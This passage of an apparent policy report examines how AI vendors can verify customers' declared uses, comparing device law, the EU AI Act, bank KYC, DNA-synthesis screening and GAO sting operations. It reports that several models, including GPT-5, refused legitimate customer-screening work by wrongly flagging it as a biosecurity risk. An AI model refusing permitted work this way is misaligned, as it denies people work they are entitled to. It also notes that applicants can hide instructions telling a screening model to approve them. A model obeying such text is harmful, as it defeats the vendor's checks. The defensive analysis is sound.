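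The 2011 draft is in one respect a better model for AI vendors than the final text. A chemical manufacturer usually cannot see what happens to a bottle after delivery, so a duty to respond to misuse may require it to investigate its customers. An AI vendor that keeps records can check its own logs and ask the customer for an explanation before withdrawing access.

### Where the comparison with device law fails

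Device regulators mainly judge the seller's purpose, while an AI vendor judges the buyer's. In the gloves case, the buyer's use of the gloves was evidence of what the manufacturer intended. An AI vendor needs to know what the buyer does, and can't infer that from its own intentions.

This makes the vendor's job harder, because sellers leave more public evidence than buyers do. A device manufacturer has to tell potential customers what its product is for, so it prints labels, buys advertisements and sends out sales staff. A company that uses a model internally doesn't have to tell anyone what the model is for, and if it uses the model to compile files on its critics, it probably won't publish anything about that.

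The comparison works better when the customer is also a seller, with its own product built on the model. If the customer declares "brand monitoring" but promises on its website to "identify the people attacking your company", the vendor can rely on the website much as the FDA would rely on an advertisement.

A narrow statement also restricts a device manufacturer, which cannot openly market a test to hospitals if it says the test is only for research. But an AI customer that declares a narrow, harmless use loses nothing unless the vendor limits its access or watches for other uses. A form that asks only for a purpose therefore gives a dishonest customer a reason to choose the most innocent one.

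The FDA and the courts can often examine shipping orders, correspondence and testimony after a sale. An AI vendor may have to decide on a customer within days, before the customer has done anything, and it cannot compel anyone to testify.

### Purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the idea of intended purpose to AI systems. It places most duties on the "provider", broadly the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system in its work is the "deployer". A vendor's customer may be either, depending on whether it sells a product built on the model or only uses one.

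Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". As with medical devices, the evidence comes from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a company that sells a homework help tool can foresee that some pupils will use it to cheat.

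A system's purpose affects whether the Act treats it as high-risk and imposes stricter duties. Annex III lists sensitive areas, such as recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a provider of a general-purpose system cannot avoid these duties by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. The provider should describe any limit "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. If it presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose.

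The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may set a high bar. Many providers advertise their products for recruitment and similar work. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form, but the principle is sensible for use declarations too, because an exclusion is more credible when the rest of the customer's material is consistent with it.

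Article 25 covers customers who change a system's purpose. Suppose a retailer buys a tool for sorting product reviews and uses it to rank job applicants. If the tool was not high-risk before and the new purpose makes it so, the retailer becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. It can also become the provider by putting its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or by substantially modifying such a system if it remains high-risk afterward.

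The original company is then no longer the provider of that system. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the company must still help the new provider with technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. It does not have this duty if it "clearly specified" that customers were not to turn the system into a high-risk one. Companies that sell AI systems therefore have a legal reason to write down which uses they exclude. Such a statement makes clear who changed the system's purpose, though it does not prevent the retailer from ranking applicants.

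The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), another law firm's summary. The relevant rules start to apply on different dates:

- **2 February 2025:** the definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.
- **2 December 2026:** new bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
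- **2 December 2027:** Article 25 and the main high-risk duties, for uses listed in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028:** the same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The new bans set separate tests for the seller and the user. A provider may not market a system if its intended purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider therefore can't rely on a harmless stated purpose when the design makes abuse easy. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. This is one place where the law judges the buyer's purpose directly, as an AI vendor has to.

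### Rewriting "brand monitoring on social media"

Medical device manufacturers already divide an intended use into parts. The Johner Institute, which advises them on regulation, quotes an international standard that lists typical elements, including the medical indication, the patients, the users, the setting and how the device works. Under the US rule *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, published in the eCFR, a device's directions may be inadequate if they omit any of its purposes. An AI vendor can adapt these ideas into a declaration with eight fields.

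The table below applies them to an invented manufacturer of coffee machines. The middle column shows what the company could write if it really wanted to monitor its brand. The last column shows what it would have to write to honestly describe tracking its critics. The declaration "Brand monitoring on social media" could cover both uses.

| Field | Monitoring the brand | Tracking critics |
|---|---|---|
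| Task | Sort posts by topic and tone, and summarise them | Sort posts by topic and tone, and summarise them |
| Data | Public posts that contain the company's name or a product name, with account names removed before the model receives them | Everything that 100 chosen accounts post, whether or not it mentions the company |
| People affected | Anyone who posts about the machines, mostly buyers | Journalists, campaigners and former employees whom the company has picked |
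| Users | Four people in the communications team, no outside clients | Four people in the communications team, no outside clients |
| Outputs | A weekly count of complaints by topic, with up to 20 unnamed examples | A file on each person, updated every day |
| Decisions supported | Which faults the engineers should fix first | Whom to threaten with a lawsuit, report to an employer or bar from events |
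| Excluded uses | Searching by author, profiling or scoring any person, inferring anyone's politics, health or location | Nothing that would prevent the tracking |
| Expected volume | About 30,000 posts a month, and up to 90,000 after a product launch | About 30,000 posts a month |

The task, the users and the normal volume are the same in both columns. One hundred accounts that each post ten times a day produce 30,000 posts in a 30-day month, so a volume limit would not distinguish the two uses. A vendor that asked only about the task, the users and the volume could not tell whether the company was tracking people.

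The data field shows the difference most clearly. The company selects posts by content to monitor its brand, but by author to track critics. Requests containing a journalist's holiday photographs or posts about local politics do not fit a declaration of brand monitoring. The outputs also differ, since a complaint count has a row for each topic and a tracking system has a record for each person. If the vendor keeps the company's requests, it may be able to check both fields against them.

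The fields for the people affected and the decisions supported matter more to the critics, but the vendor will find them harder to check. It may not recognise a former employee from a post, and it will not see a letter that the company sends to somebody's employer. The fields are still worth including because a dishonest company would have to lie specifically to fill them in. If one of its targets later shows the vendor such a letter, the company cannot claim that "brand monitoring" covered it.

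The excluded uses should be just as specific. "No searching by author" is easier to check than "no unlawful surveillance", which leaves room for argument about what is lawful. The vendor should ask the applicant to write its own exclusions. A checklist would show a liar which answers to give, and the vendor would get little more than the kind of certification that the FDA considered insufficient.

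A company that tracks its critics would naturally copy the middle column. Its requests would then either match that column, which would make tracking less convenient, or contradict it. The company could still track critics by replacing each name with a code number, sending each critic's posts separately and putting the names back afterwards. It could also find the author of an unnamed post by searching for its exact words. But a vendor that knew the declared output was a count by topic would have some reason to ask why the model was writing 100 separate summaries.

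Honest companies sometimes need names too. The coffee-machine manufacturer may want to answer a customer whose machine has caught fire, and it can't do that from a weekly count. It should declare a separate task: drafting replies to people who have contacted the company, using their account names and their messages to it, and keeping no profile afterwards. If it instead deleted "with account names removed" from its first declaration, it would get permission for far more than it needs.

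A declaration can also be too precise. If the company had promised exactly 30,000 posts a month, it could be in breach after releasing a badly designed kettle that people posted about more than usual. The vendor should accept ranges and specify which changes the customer has to report. The company should be able to add the kettle's name to its search terms without a new declaration, because it is still selecting posts by what they say about its products. But if it adds the name of a journalist who reviewed the kettle, it should have to file a new one, even if the number of posts hardly changes.

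## Verifying the customer and the stated use

However precise a declaration is, the customer wrote it, and the vendor still has to decide whether to believe it. The vendor needs answers to three questions:

- Identity: is the applicant who it says it is?
- Legitimacy: is it the sort of person or organisation that does this work?
- Use: will it do this work with the model?

Suppose the director of a security firm applies to use an AI model for penetration testing. Her passport helps establish her identity, and her firm's accreditation shows that it does this kind of work. Neither shows whether she will use the model to test a client's network or to break into a former business partner's.

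| Evidence | Identity | Legitimacy | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport and live selfie | Strong, for the person | None | None |
| Entry in a company register | Shows that the company exists, but not that the applicant speaks for it | Weak | None |
| Working email address at the company's domain | Links the applicant to the company, if the domain really is the company's | Weak | None |
| Accreditation, certificates, published work | Weak | Strong | Weak: makes the declared use plausible |
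| Approval of a particular project by a client or employer | Weak | Moderate | Moderate: somebody else knows about the project and has agreed to it |
| The customer's requests after approval | None | Weak | Strong, if the vendor keeps them and they reveal the purpose |

Even with a genuine passport, the director could lie about her plans or let a colleague use her account. The identity check is still worth doing, because it lets the vendor recognise her if she applies again after a ban.

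Before approval, a vendor's best evidence of how an applicant will use the model usually comes from someone other than the applicant. If the applicant is a firm hired to test a client's network, for example, the client can confirm the dates of the test and the systems it covers. But the client knows only about its own test, and the firm may have other plans for the model.

### How banks check a new customer

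Banks face the same questions when they open an account. The international standard is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The recommendation does not bind banks directly, but countries write it into their own laws. Under it, a bank should:

1. identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent documents or data
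2. identify the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and take reasonable steps to verify who that is
3. understand the purpose and intended nature of the relationship, and ask about it where appropriate
4. keep checking that transactions fit what it knows about the customer

A bank that cannot complete these checks should not open the account, and should consider reporting the customer to the authorities.

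The beneficial owner matters because a company can put an innocent person forward. A criminal whom a vendor has banned could set up a company and make his cousin the director. The cousin's passport and the company's registration would both be genuine. Under the FATF standard, a bank has to look through layers of companies to find the people who hold a controlling share, often set at 25%. If there are no such people, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If it finds no one, it identifies a senior manager.

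In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has imposed similar duties on banks since May 2018 through its customer due diligence rule. When a company first opens an account, the bank must identify every individual who owns at least 25% of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. If five partners each own 20%, none meets the ownership threshold, so the bank might record only the one who manages the firm.

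The bank may also rely on the company's own statement of who owns it, unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on that statement. It must verify the identities of the people named but not their ownership, so even in banking an important part of the check rests on what the customer declares.

Bank rules on establishing a customer's purpose are of limited help to AI vendors. An American bank must understand the nature and purpose of a customer relationship to build a risk profile of the customer, but FinCEN accepts that the bank can often infer the purpose from the type of account or customer. A payroll account, for example, is for paying staff, and the bank will see the payments go out each month. Access to a general-purpose model implies no particular purpose, so an AI vendor has to ask for much more detail than a bank usually needs.

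Banks check riskier customers more thoroughly. For them, the FATF suggests getting more information about the intended relationship, asking where the money comes from and why the customer wants particular transactions, and having a senior manager approve the account. AI vendors do something similar when they ask for more evidence before granting access to more dangerous capabilities.

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed extending KYC to companies that rent out computing power, for customers who buy enough of it to train the most advanced AI models. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them. A cloud company can tell from the size of an order that a customer may be training a large model, but it learns much less about what the model is for. It would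 also hardly notice a criminal who rents access to a finished model, because that takes very little computing.

### How DNA suppliers establish a legitimate need

The closest parallel to dual-use AI is probably the trade in synthetic DNA. A laboratory sends a supplier the sequence it wants, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. Some sequences come from dangerous pathogens or toxins. Suppliers call these "sequences of concern", and a vaccine developer may need the same ones as somebody trying to build a weapon.

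*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four policies issued in 2024: a US government framework, British guidance, an industry protocol and an international standard. All four treat the customer's identity, legitimacy and legitimate use as separate questions. A supplier should verify identity for every order, and the other two when the order contains a sequence of concern. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the identity check under the US framework covered the contact's name, institution, address and contact details.

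All four policies also tell suppliers to ask for a written description of the intended use when an order contains a sequence of concern. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often write only "research purposes". Even a fuller description may not help much if the person reading it doesn't know the field. At one workshop, a participant with a PhD in biomedical engineering had to judge orders for sequences derived from several organisms, including a malaria parasite and a plant bacterium, and gained new respect for the people who do the screening.

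Two staff members of IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that publishes standard forms for suppliers, co-wrote the paper. IBBIS still asks for the written description but does not rely on it. If the customer's institution has a biosafety officer who has reviewed the project and signs the form, the supplier does not have to assess the planned use. The decision then falls to someone who understands the work and can visit the laboratory. However, an approval does not list everyone who may join the project or every sequence they may order, and suppliers sometimes struggle to reach the officer while an impatient customer waits.

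Plenty of good laboratories have no such officer. An early draft of the IBBIS form expected a signature from any established life-science institution, until reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. IBBIS now recommends that suppliers look for at least two other signs that such an institution is legitimate:

- It is an established legal entity.
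- It provides biosafety oversight or training.
- It has a life-science mission and belongs to the scientific community.
- It has regulatory approval or certification for work with biological materials.

A fraudulent start-up could probably register as a legal entity and might pass as having a scientific mission. The supplier should therefore also ask why the customer needs the sequence, and look for publications, grants, collaborations or business plans that fit the answer. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that this is laborious and that such evidence can be hard to connect to a specific sequence.

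Simple identity checks also cause problems. A university email address suggests that a customer is legitimate, but suppliers report that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses even when they work for a well-known university. Refusing customers because they use personal addresses would turn many of these researchers away. Suppliers also worried that customers would take offence at having to prove their "legitimacy".

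### What the current US policy requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) with an approved system, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

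The main change in nucleic acid synthesis screening is who verifies suppliers' screening. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the old system relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify the screening systems. AI vendors' customer checks have no comparable outside standard.

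A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a supplier that serves only those laboratories has little reason to pay for screening.

In separate guidance, ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, recommends that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern verify that each recipient is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer. The new policy will replace the relevant parts of this guidance once it is fully in force.

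DNA suppliers have varied in how they check orders. In June 2025 NIST ordered DNA containing fragments of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, for use in developing diagnostic tests. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, suppliers asked follow-up questions about nine of the twelve orders and processed the other three without any. NIST gives three possible reasons why some suppliers asked nothing: they did not screen for dangerous sequences, they judged these ones safe, or they recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The last would be reasonable. Because NIST was a genuine customer, the exercise measured how often suppliers ask questions, but not whether they would detect a customer who lied.

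### A trial of automated customer checks

In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that verifying the customer behind a flagged order costs £73, while screening the sequence costs 53 pence. They tested whether language models could do part of the customer verification more cheaply.

They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers, whom they found through publications, patents and news articles, and gave each one an invented order for a protein of concern. Some of the researchers had never worked on anything similar, and some belonged to institutions on a US sanctions list. Five models, each tested with and without specialised databases, then had to check:

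- whether the customer worked at the institution
- whether the institution was a genuine life-science organisation
- whether the email domain belonged to it
- whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions or export-control list
- whether either had done work relevant to the order

On every task except the search for relevant work, the model had to flag a concern, clear the customer or mark the case as undecided. Two of the paper's authors, who work on customer screening, did the same tasks by hand.

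| | Best AI set-up (Gemini 2.5 Pro with databases) | Human screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag decisions | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The AI figures for cost and time include having a person read the model's report. The savings are so large that most objections to the method probably wouldn't eliminate them. The accuracy result is less secure because, with 41 profiles, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 10 to 14 percentage points. The lead author also decided which answers were correct while knowing who had given them, and the team had refined the models' instructions much more than it had trained the human screeners.

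The trial counted false alarms as errors, so an error did not necessarily mean approving a dangerous customer. The most worrying regional pattern concerned email domains. Averaged across the AI set-ups, the models failed to flag a problem with the domain in 15% of all checks on Chinese customers, compared with under 5% elsewhere. They tended to overlook personal addresses when the researcher was otherwise reputable. Given what suppliers say about researchers in Africa, such a flag should lead to a question rather than a refusal.

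The profiles described real people who had public records and were not trying to deceive anyone. Acelas and colleagues ran a separate test with a fabricated customer from "PathoSense Labs". The customer's address was pathosense.org, while a real Belgian biotechnology company uses pathosense.com. All ten AI set-ups caught most of the other warning signs, but eight found accurate information about the Belgian company and used it to clear the impostor.

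The information was true but about somebody else. To avoid this mistake, a reviewer has to confirm the link between the applicant and the organisation, for example by phoning the real company on a number the applicant did not supply. One fabricated profile is not enough to estimate a general error rate. The models in the trial also all dated from before November 2025, so newer ones might do better.

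Acelas and colleagues also warn that when a model reads applications, an applicant can hide instructions in a document or on a web page telling the model to approve the application. AI vendors that screen customers this way face the same risk. They can reduce it by keeping the applicant's text separate from the model's instructions and by checking the important facts against a database. In the trial, several models, including GPT-5, often refused to do the screening because they mistakenly flagged it as a biosecurity risk.

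None of the five tasks tested whether the customer would use the DNA as stated. The search for relevant work came closest, but it can show only that the stated use is plausible. A person still had to decide whether to ship each order, and the trial did not measure how good those decisions were.

### Identity checks by OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that use its models through the API. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, someone had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limits a person who wants to open dozens of accounts, since one ID can verify only about four organisations a year. But the check links an organisation to a person without showing who owns the organisation, so a banned criminal could still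 have a relative show ID instead.

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that verifying accounts was not enough because criminals can take over a machine that is already logging in. OpenAI has since dealt with part of this problem in its cybersecurity programme. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, KYC identity checks and an assessment of signals such as the health of their device. Since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device to log in. A stolen password alone no longer gives access. The passkey does not stop a member who lied on the application, because that member has the device.

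Both companies use an outside firm, Persona, to check identity documents. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it might also ask some consumers for an ID or a selfie. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal.

For its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic asks for more. An organisation applies as follows:

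1. An owner or administrator signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal from the account that will use Claude, and applies as a business.
2. The applicant shows a physical photo ID, since photocopies don't count, and may have to take a live selfie. The organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.
3. The applicant describes the team's security work and how it will use Claude.
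4. The organisation states that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, the tier that covers penetration testing, these include company-controlled devices and background checks on staff.
5. Red Team applicants supply evidence that they do this work.
6. The applicant accepts the terms and submits. After that, nobody can edit or withdraw the application.

Checking photo ID, company details and security controls verifies almost nothing about the declared use. Anthropic also doesn't list ownership among the details it tells organisations to prepare, although this would help to catch a banned customer using a new company.

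The evidence for Red Team Access mostly concerns the testing firm's legitimacy. The firm needs only one strong proof in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws. The CVE credit seems the weakest of these. It shows that somebody at the firm found and properly reported a flaw, which is good evidence of skill, but an impostor could now do the same with a generally available model.

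Anthropic prefers links that its reviewers can check independently, such as a certification body's directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These checks help guard against look-alikes.

In the October 2026 version of its guide, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. Its current targets vary by tier. The two-day target for Defense Access leaves time for automated identity checks and a quick reading of the declaration, but little for tracking down a client.

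The earlier version also listed the grounds for refusal, such as the nature of an organisation's work and the legal environment it operates in. Anthropic is concerned partly that, in some legal environments, somebody might divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give them access.

An honest applicant can fail on several of these grounds. A firm might have a perfect record and a truthful declaration, but if its government can order it to hand over its tools, no document it supplied would remove that risk. Anthropic is right to consider this, but a refusal is therefore poor evidence that the applicant lied. The later version of the guide omits the list of grounds, so a firm that Anthropic turns down is less able to tell whether better evidence would help.

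### Reviewing a small security firm

Suppose Wharfe Testing, a fictional five-person firm in Leeds, applies for Red Team Access. It declares that two testers will use Claude to write exploits for flaws they find in the web applications and office networks of about 15 British clients a year. It also declares that the testers will stay within a scope each client has agreed to in writing.

The firm has no accreditation or CVE credit. Under Anthropic's rules for smaller firms, it must therefore show that its business registration is at least a year old, that it advertises testing services publicly, that at least two of its testers hold offensive security certificates, and that it has done recent work for a client. It sends all of this. The reviewer finds the following:

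| Evidence | What the reviewer can confirm | Gap | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | The company is 14 months old and the applicant is a director | A foreign company owns 60% of the shares | Who owns the foreign company, and do they direct the testers' work? |
| Director's passport and selfie | The applicant is the person in the register | Two other people will use the model | Who are they, and who carried out their background checks? |
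| Website | It describes penetration testing, and the director's email uses its domain | The domain is five weeks old, and an older firm has almost the same name | Why is the site newer than the company, and are the two firms connected? |
| Two certificates | The issuer's directory lists both testers | One tester's public profile names a different employer | Can the tester confirm the job, using a contact that the reviewer found? |
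| Redacted test report | The findings are technically plausible | Anyone could have written or copied it | Which client was it for, and may the reviewer phone them? |
| Use declaration | It is consistent with the website | It names no systems that the firm will test | Which tests come next, and who has authorised them? |

Each gap could have an innocent explanation. The foreign company may belong to a relative who lent the director money, the website may be new because the firm changed its name, and testers often freelance. If the reviewer refused every applicant with such a gap, small firms would suffer most, because they have the fewest public records.

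The reviewer should first look into why Wharfe's name is similar to an older firm's, because most of the other evidence is worthless if Wharfe has borrowed that firm's reputation. The reviewer can settle this by phoning the older firm on its published number and asking whether it knows Wharfe. Asking only Wharfe would repeat the mistake made with PathoSense.

The client reference is the next most valuable item. The reviewer should look up the client in the company register, ring its switchboard and ask for the person who commissioned the test. Confirmation from that person would show that Wharfe has carried out at least one authorised test, which is strong evidence of legitimacy. An accomplice could pose as a client, so it helps if the client has existed for several years and has an obvious business of its own.

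The reviewer needs to ask about particular jobs to learn about future use. Wharfe could name the web domains and network addresses it expects to test over the next three months and provide the signed authorisations. If confidentiality prevents it from naming clients that early, it could agree to send the details before each test begins. The reviewer can check who owns the addresses, and Anthropic can later compare them with the systems in Wharfe's requests.

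Wharfe has also misunderstood which approval it needs. Membership of the programme alone does not cover work for clients, so after joining, Wharfe must apply separately for approval as a managed service. In a managed service, its staff use Claude and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic asks applicants how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer must sign off the application. These questions are much closer to Wharfe's real use than its passport checks are, so the reviewer should ask for the answers now.

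A patient criminal could meet some of the requirements for smaller firms by registering a company, waiting a year, putting up a website and forging a report. Recruiting two certified testers would be harder, though he could hire freelancers and tell them the work was legitimate. An honest firm that opened ten months ago would fail, however good its testers and clients were. The waiting period makes fraud slower and more expensive, but the reviewer would learn more from calling the client.

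## Why applicants misdescribe their use and how often checks catch them

Applicants misdescribe their use because the truth may lead to a refusal, a longer review or a narrower approval, and a false answer takes no longer to write. Some harmless applicants have this motive too. A researcher who studies how extremists recruit might write "text classification" because the full description sounds alarming. How often applicants lie depends largely on what they could lose by lying and how likely they think the vendor is to find out.

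### When lying costs nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a situation in which one party knows something and can tell a second party anything without direct penalty, and the second party acts on what it hears. They found that the message can convey more when the two parties' interests are closer.

In the worst case for an AI vendor, every applicant wants access, whatever they plan to use it for. Suppose one applicant in a hundred is a criminal, and every applicant knows that "authorised penetration testing" is an acceptable answer. All hundred will give that answer, so the vendor's estimate of the chance that any one of them is a criminal stays at one in a hundred.

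The vendor can learn more from a declaration if its interests partly agree with the applicant's. In Crawford and Sobel's main example, the informed party knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose this number is the amount of access an applicant needs, and the vendor wants to grant exactly that amount while the applicant wants slightly more. If the applicant wants 0.05 more, the vendor can't rely on an exact figure, because it has to expect exaggeration. But the applicant can still credibly indicate which of up to three bands the need falls in, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If the applicant wants at least 0.25 more, the vendor can learn nothing from what the applicant says. This is an argument for a few broad access tiers, since a mostly honest customer has less reason to exaggerate from one tier to the next than along a fine scale. Broad tiers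 don't help with a criminal who wants the top tier regardless of need.

Real forms work slightly better than the theory predicts, because some applicants don't know which answers are acceptable. A man who wants software to read his wife's messages may say so because he believes marriage makes it legal.

### Evidence that costs a liar more

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how evidence can separate people when their statements can't. In his example, some workers produce work worth 1 and others produce work worth 2. Employers can't tell them apart directly, but education can separate the two groups even if it teaches them nothing. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education raises a worker's pay by 1, so it is worthwhile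 for the more productive workers, whose cost is 0.75, but not for the others, whose cost would be 1.5.

The requirement has to be set at the right level. If employers asked for half a unit, both groups would get it, and if they asked for three units, neither would.

An AI vendor should likewise ask for evidence that is easy for an honest applicant to provide and hard for a dishonest one to fake. A security firm with real clients can ask one of them to take a reviewer's call. A fraudster has to invent a client with a plausible history and find someone to pose as that client on the phone. Showing a passport is equally easy for both applicants, so asking for one deters only people who have reason to fear being identified.

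To deter a fraudster, a check must also cost him more to pass than access is worth to him. If a fake client costs $5,000 and access is worth $50,000, he will pay for the fake client. AI has also made some older signals easier to fake. A fluent project description or a realistic test report used to take knowledge and time, but a language model can now write one in minutes.

### How likely detection has to be

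The vendor can also deter a lie by making it risky. Let G be the applicant's gain from misuse that the vendor does not detect, F the penalty if the vendor catches him, and q the probability that it does. The liar gains G with probability 1 − q and loses F with probability q, so on average lying pays when

(1 − q)G > qF

Adding qG to both sides gives G > q(G + F). The vendor therefore deters the lie when

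q ≥ G / (G + F)

If an applicant gains $50,000 by lying and the penalty is $10,000, the vendor has to catch about 83% of liars to make lying unprofitable. If the penalty is $200,000, catching 20% is enough.

The formula assumes that an applicant who tells the truth gets nothing, and that a liar loses the whole gain when the vendor catches him. Neither has to be true. An honest applicant might get a lower tier of access that is worth H to him, in which case q has to be at least (G − H) / (G + F). If the liar keeps his gain even after the vendor catches him, for example because he has already sold the stolen data, q has to be at least G / F. The table shows the detection rate the vendor needs in each case when G is $50,000.

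| Penalty if caught | Truth earns nothing | Truth earns $20,000 | Liar keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% | Impossible |
| $10,000 | 83% | 50% | Impossible |
| $50,000 | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| $200,000 | 20% | 12% | 25% |

The first row describes an applicant whom no contractual penalty can affect. The third column is more encouraging because it shows that a vendor can reduce lying by offering something useful to applicants who tell the truth. The last column applies when a few of the model's answers are enough to do the damage.

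The cost of preparing a lie works the same way as H. If the fraudster has to spend $30,000 on false evidence, the 83% in the table falls to 33%. Penalties and evidence that is expensive to fake can therefore partly substitute for each other.

The formula also assumes that the applicant tries only once, knows the odds, and cares only about the average result. If a refusal has no consequences and each attempt is independent, a vendor that catches 80% of false applications has a 67% chance of approving at least one of five. Applicants may also misjudge q, so a vendor with good checks that nobody knows about will catch liars without deterring them.

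### Invented companies and radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has measured detection directly by sending fake applicants through real checks. Several of its tests involved licences for sealed radioactive sources. Construction companies use small sources in moisture gauges, and a terrorist could scatter the same material over an area with a dirty bomb.

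*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office registered two companies that existed only on paper. The investigators sent almost identical applications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and to a state that issued its own licences.

An NRC examiner called nine days later to ask for corrections, including a certification that the company would return its machines to its office before moving them to a new construction site. The company had no office or construction site, but the investigators faxed the certification, and the NRC approved the application four days after their last correction. The process took four weeks.

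The state's examiner also called, after ten days, but she said she would inspect the company's office and storage facilities before granting a licence. The investigators withdrew the application. The different outcome is roughly what Spence's theory predicts, because the fax had cost them nothing, while for a visit they would have had to rent and equip premises.

The NRC already had a list of 12 checks, such as searching for the company online, but examiners could skip them if they saw no reason for suspicion. That rule works poorly against competent liars, who avoid raising suspicion. Kutz and colleagues thought a web search or a few phone calls would have raised serious doubts.

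The NRC later told examiners to visit every unknown applicant, and GAO tested the new rule. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators rented vacant space for three invented companies and left it unfurnished. One of the companies got a licence and the other two did not. Woodward (2017) explains the difference in *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*. In the two unsuccessful applications, officials asked specific questions that the investigator struggled to answer, wanted to see the safety equipment in place, and could not verify the company's references or work history. In the successful one, the official accepted very general answers and repeated assurances that the company took safety seriously, then handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

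A site visit therefore helps only if the visitor is prepared to disbelieve the applicant. Three cases are too few to give a detection rate. If they were a random sample, catching two of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

In both tests the investigators also altered the licence they had obtained. In 2007 they removed the quantity limit, and two suppliers agreed to ship machines containing more material than the NRC had approved. One supplier offered twice as many machines as they had asked for, with a discount. In 2016 they showed the genuine licence to one seller and an altered version to another, and the two orders together came to a more dangerous quantity than the licence allowed.

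For its next test, GAO forged licences instead of applying for one. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, investigators set up five shell companies with websites and made the licences from images they found online. Two sellers accepted the forgeries, and a third order failed because the licence was identified as a fake. GAO had been asking the NRC since 2016 to make sellers confirm these licences with the regulator. The commissioners could not agree on a rule in March 2024, and two years later GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

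AI vendors face the same weakness when a customer reaches the model through another company. An approval email like Fintable's is easy to edit, so a reseller should ask the vendor whether the approval is real and what it covers.

Another GAO test involved something close to a use declaration. The US Department of Defense sells surplus equipment to the public, and buyers of sensitive items need an "end use certificate", which is supposed to ensure that they are legitimate. *Investigative Operations* (Kutz, 2007) reports that investigators applied using invented identities and false documents. An official noticed that one applicant had no credit history, but phoned the applicant himself, who had a reason to lie, to ask why. The investigator gave an excuse and sent a forged utility bill, and the official approved him. GAO used the certificate to buy parts for the F-14 fighter, which only Iran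 was still flying.

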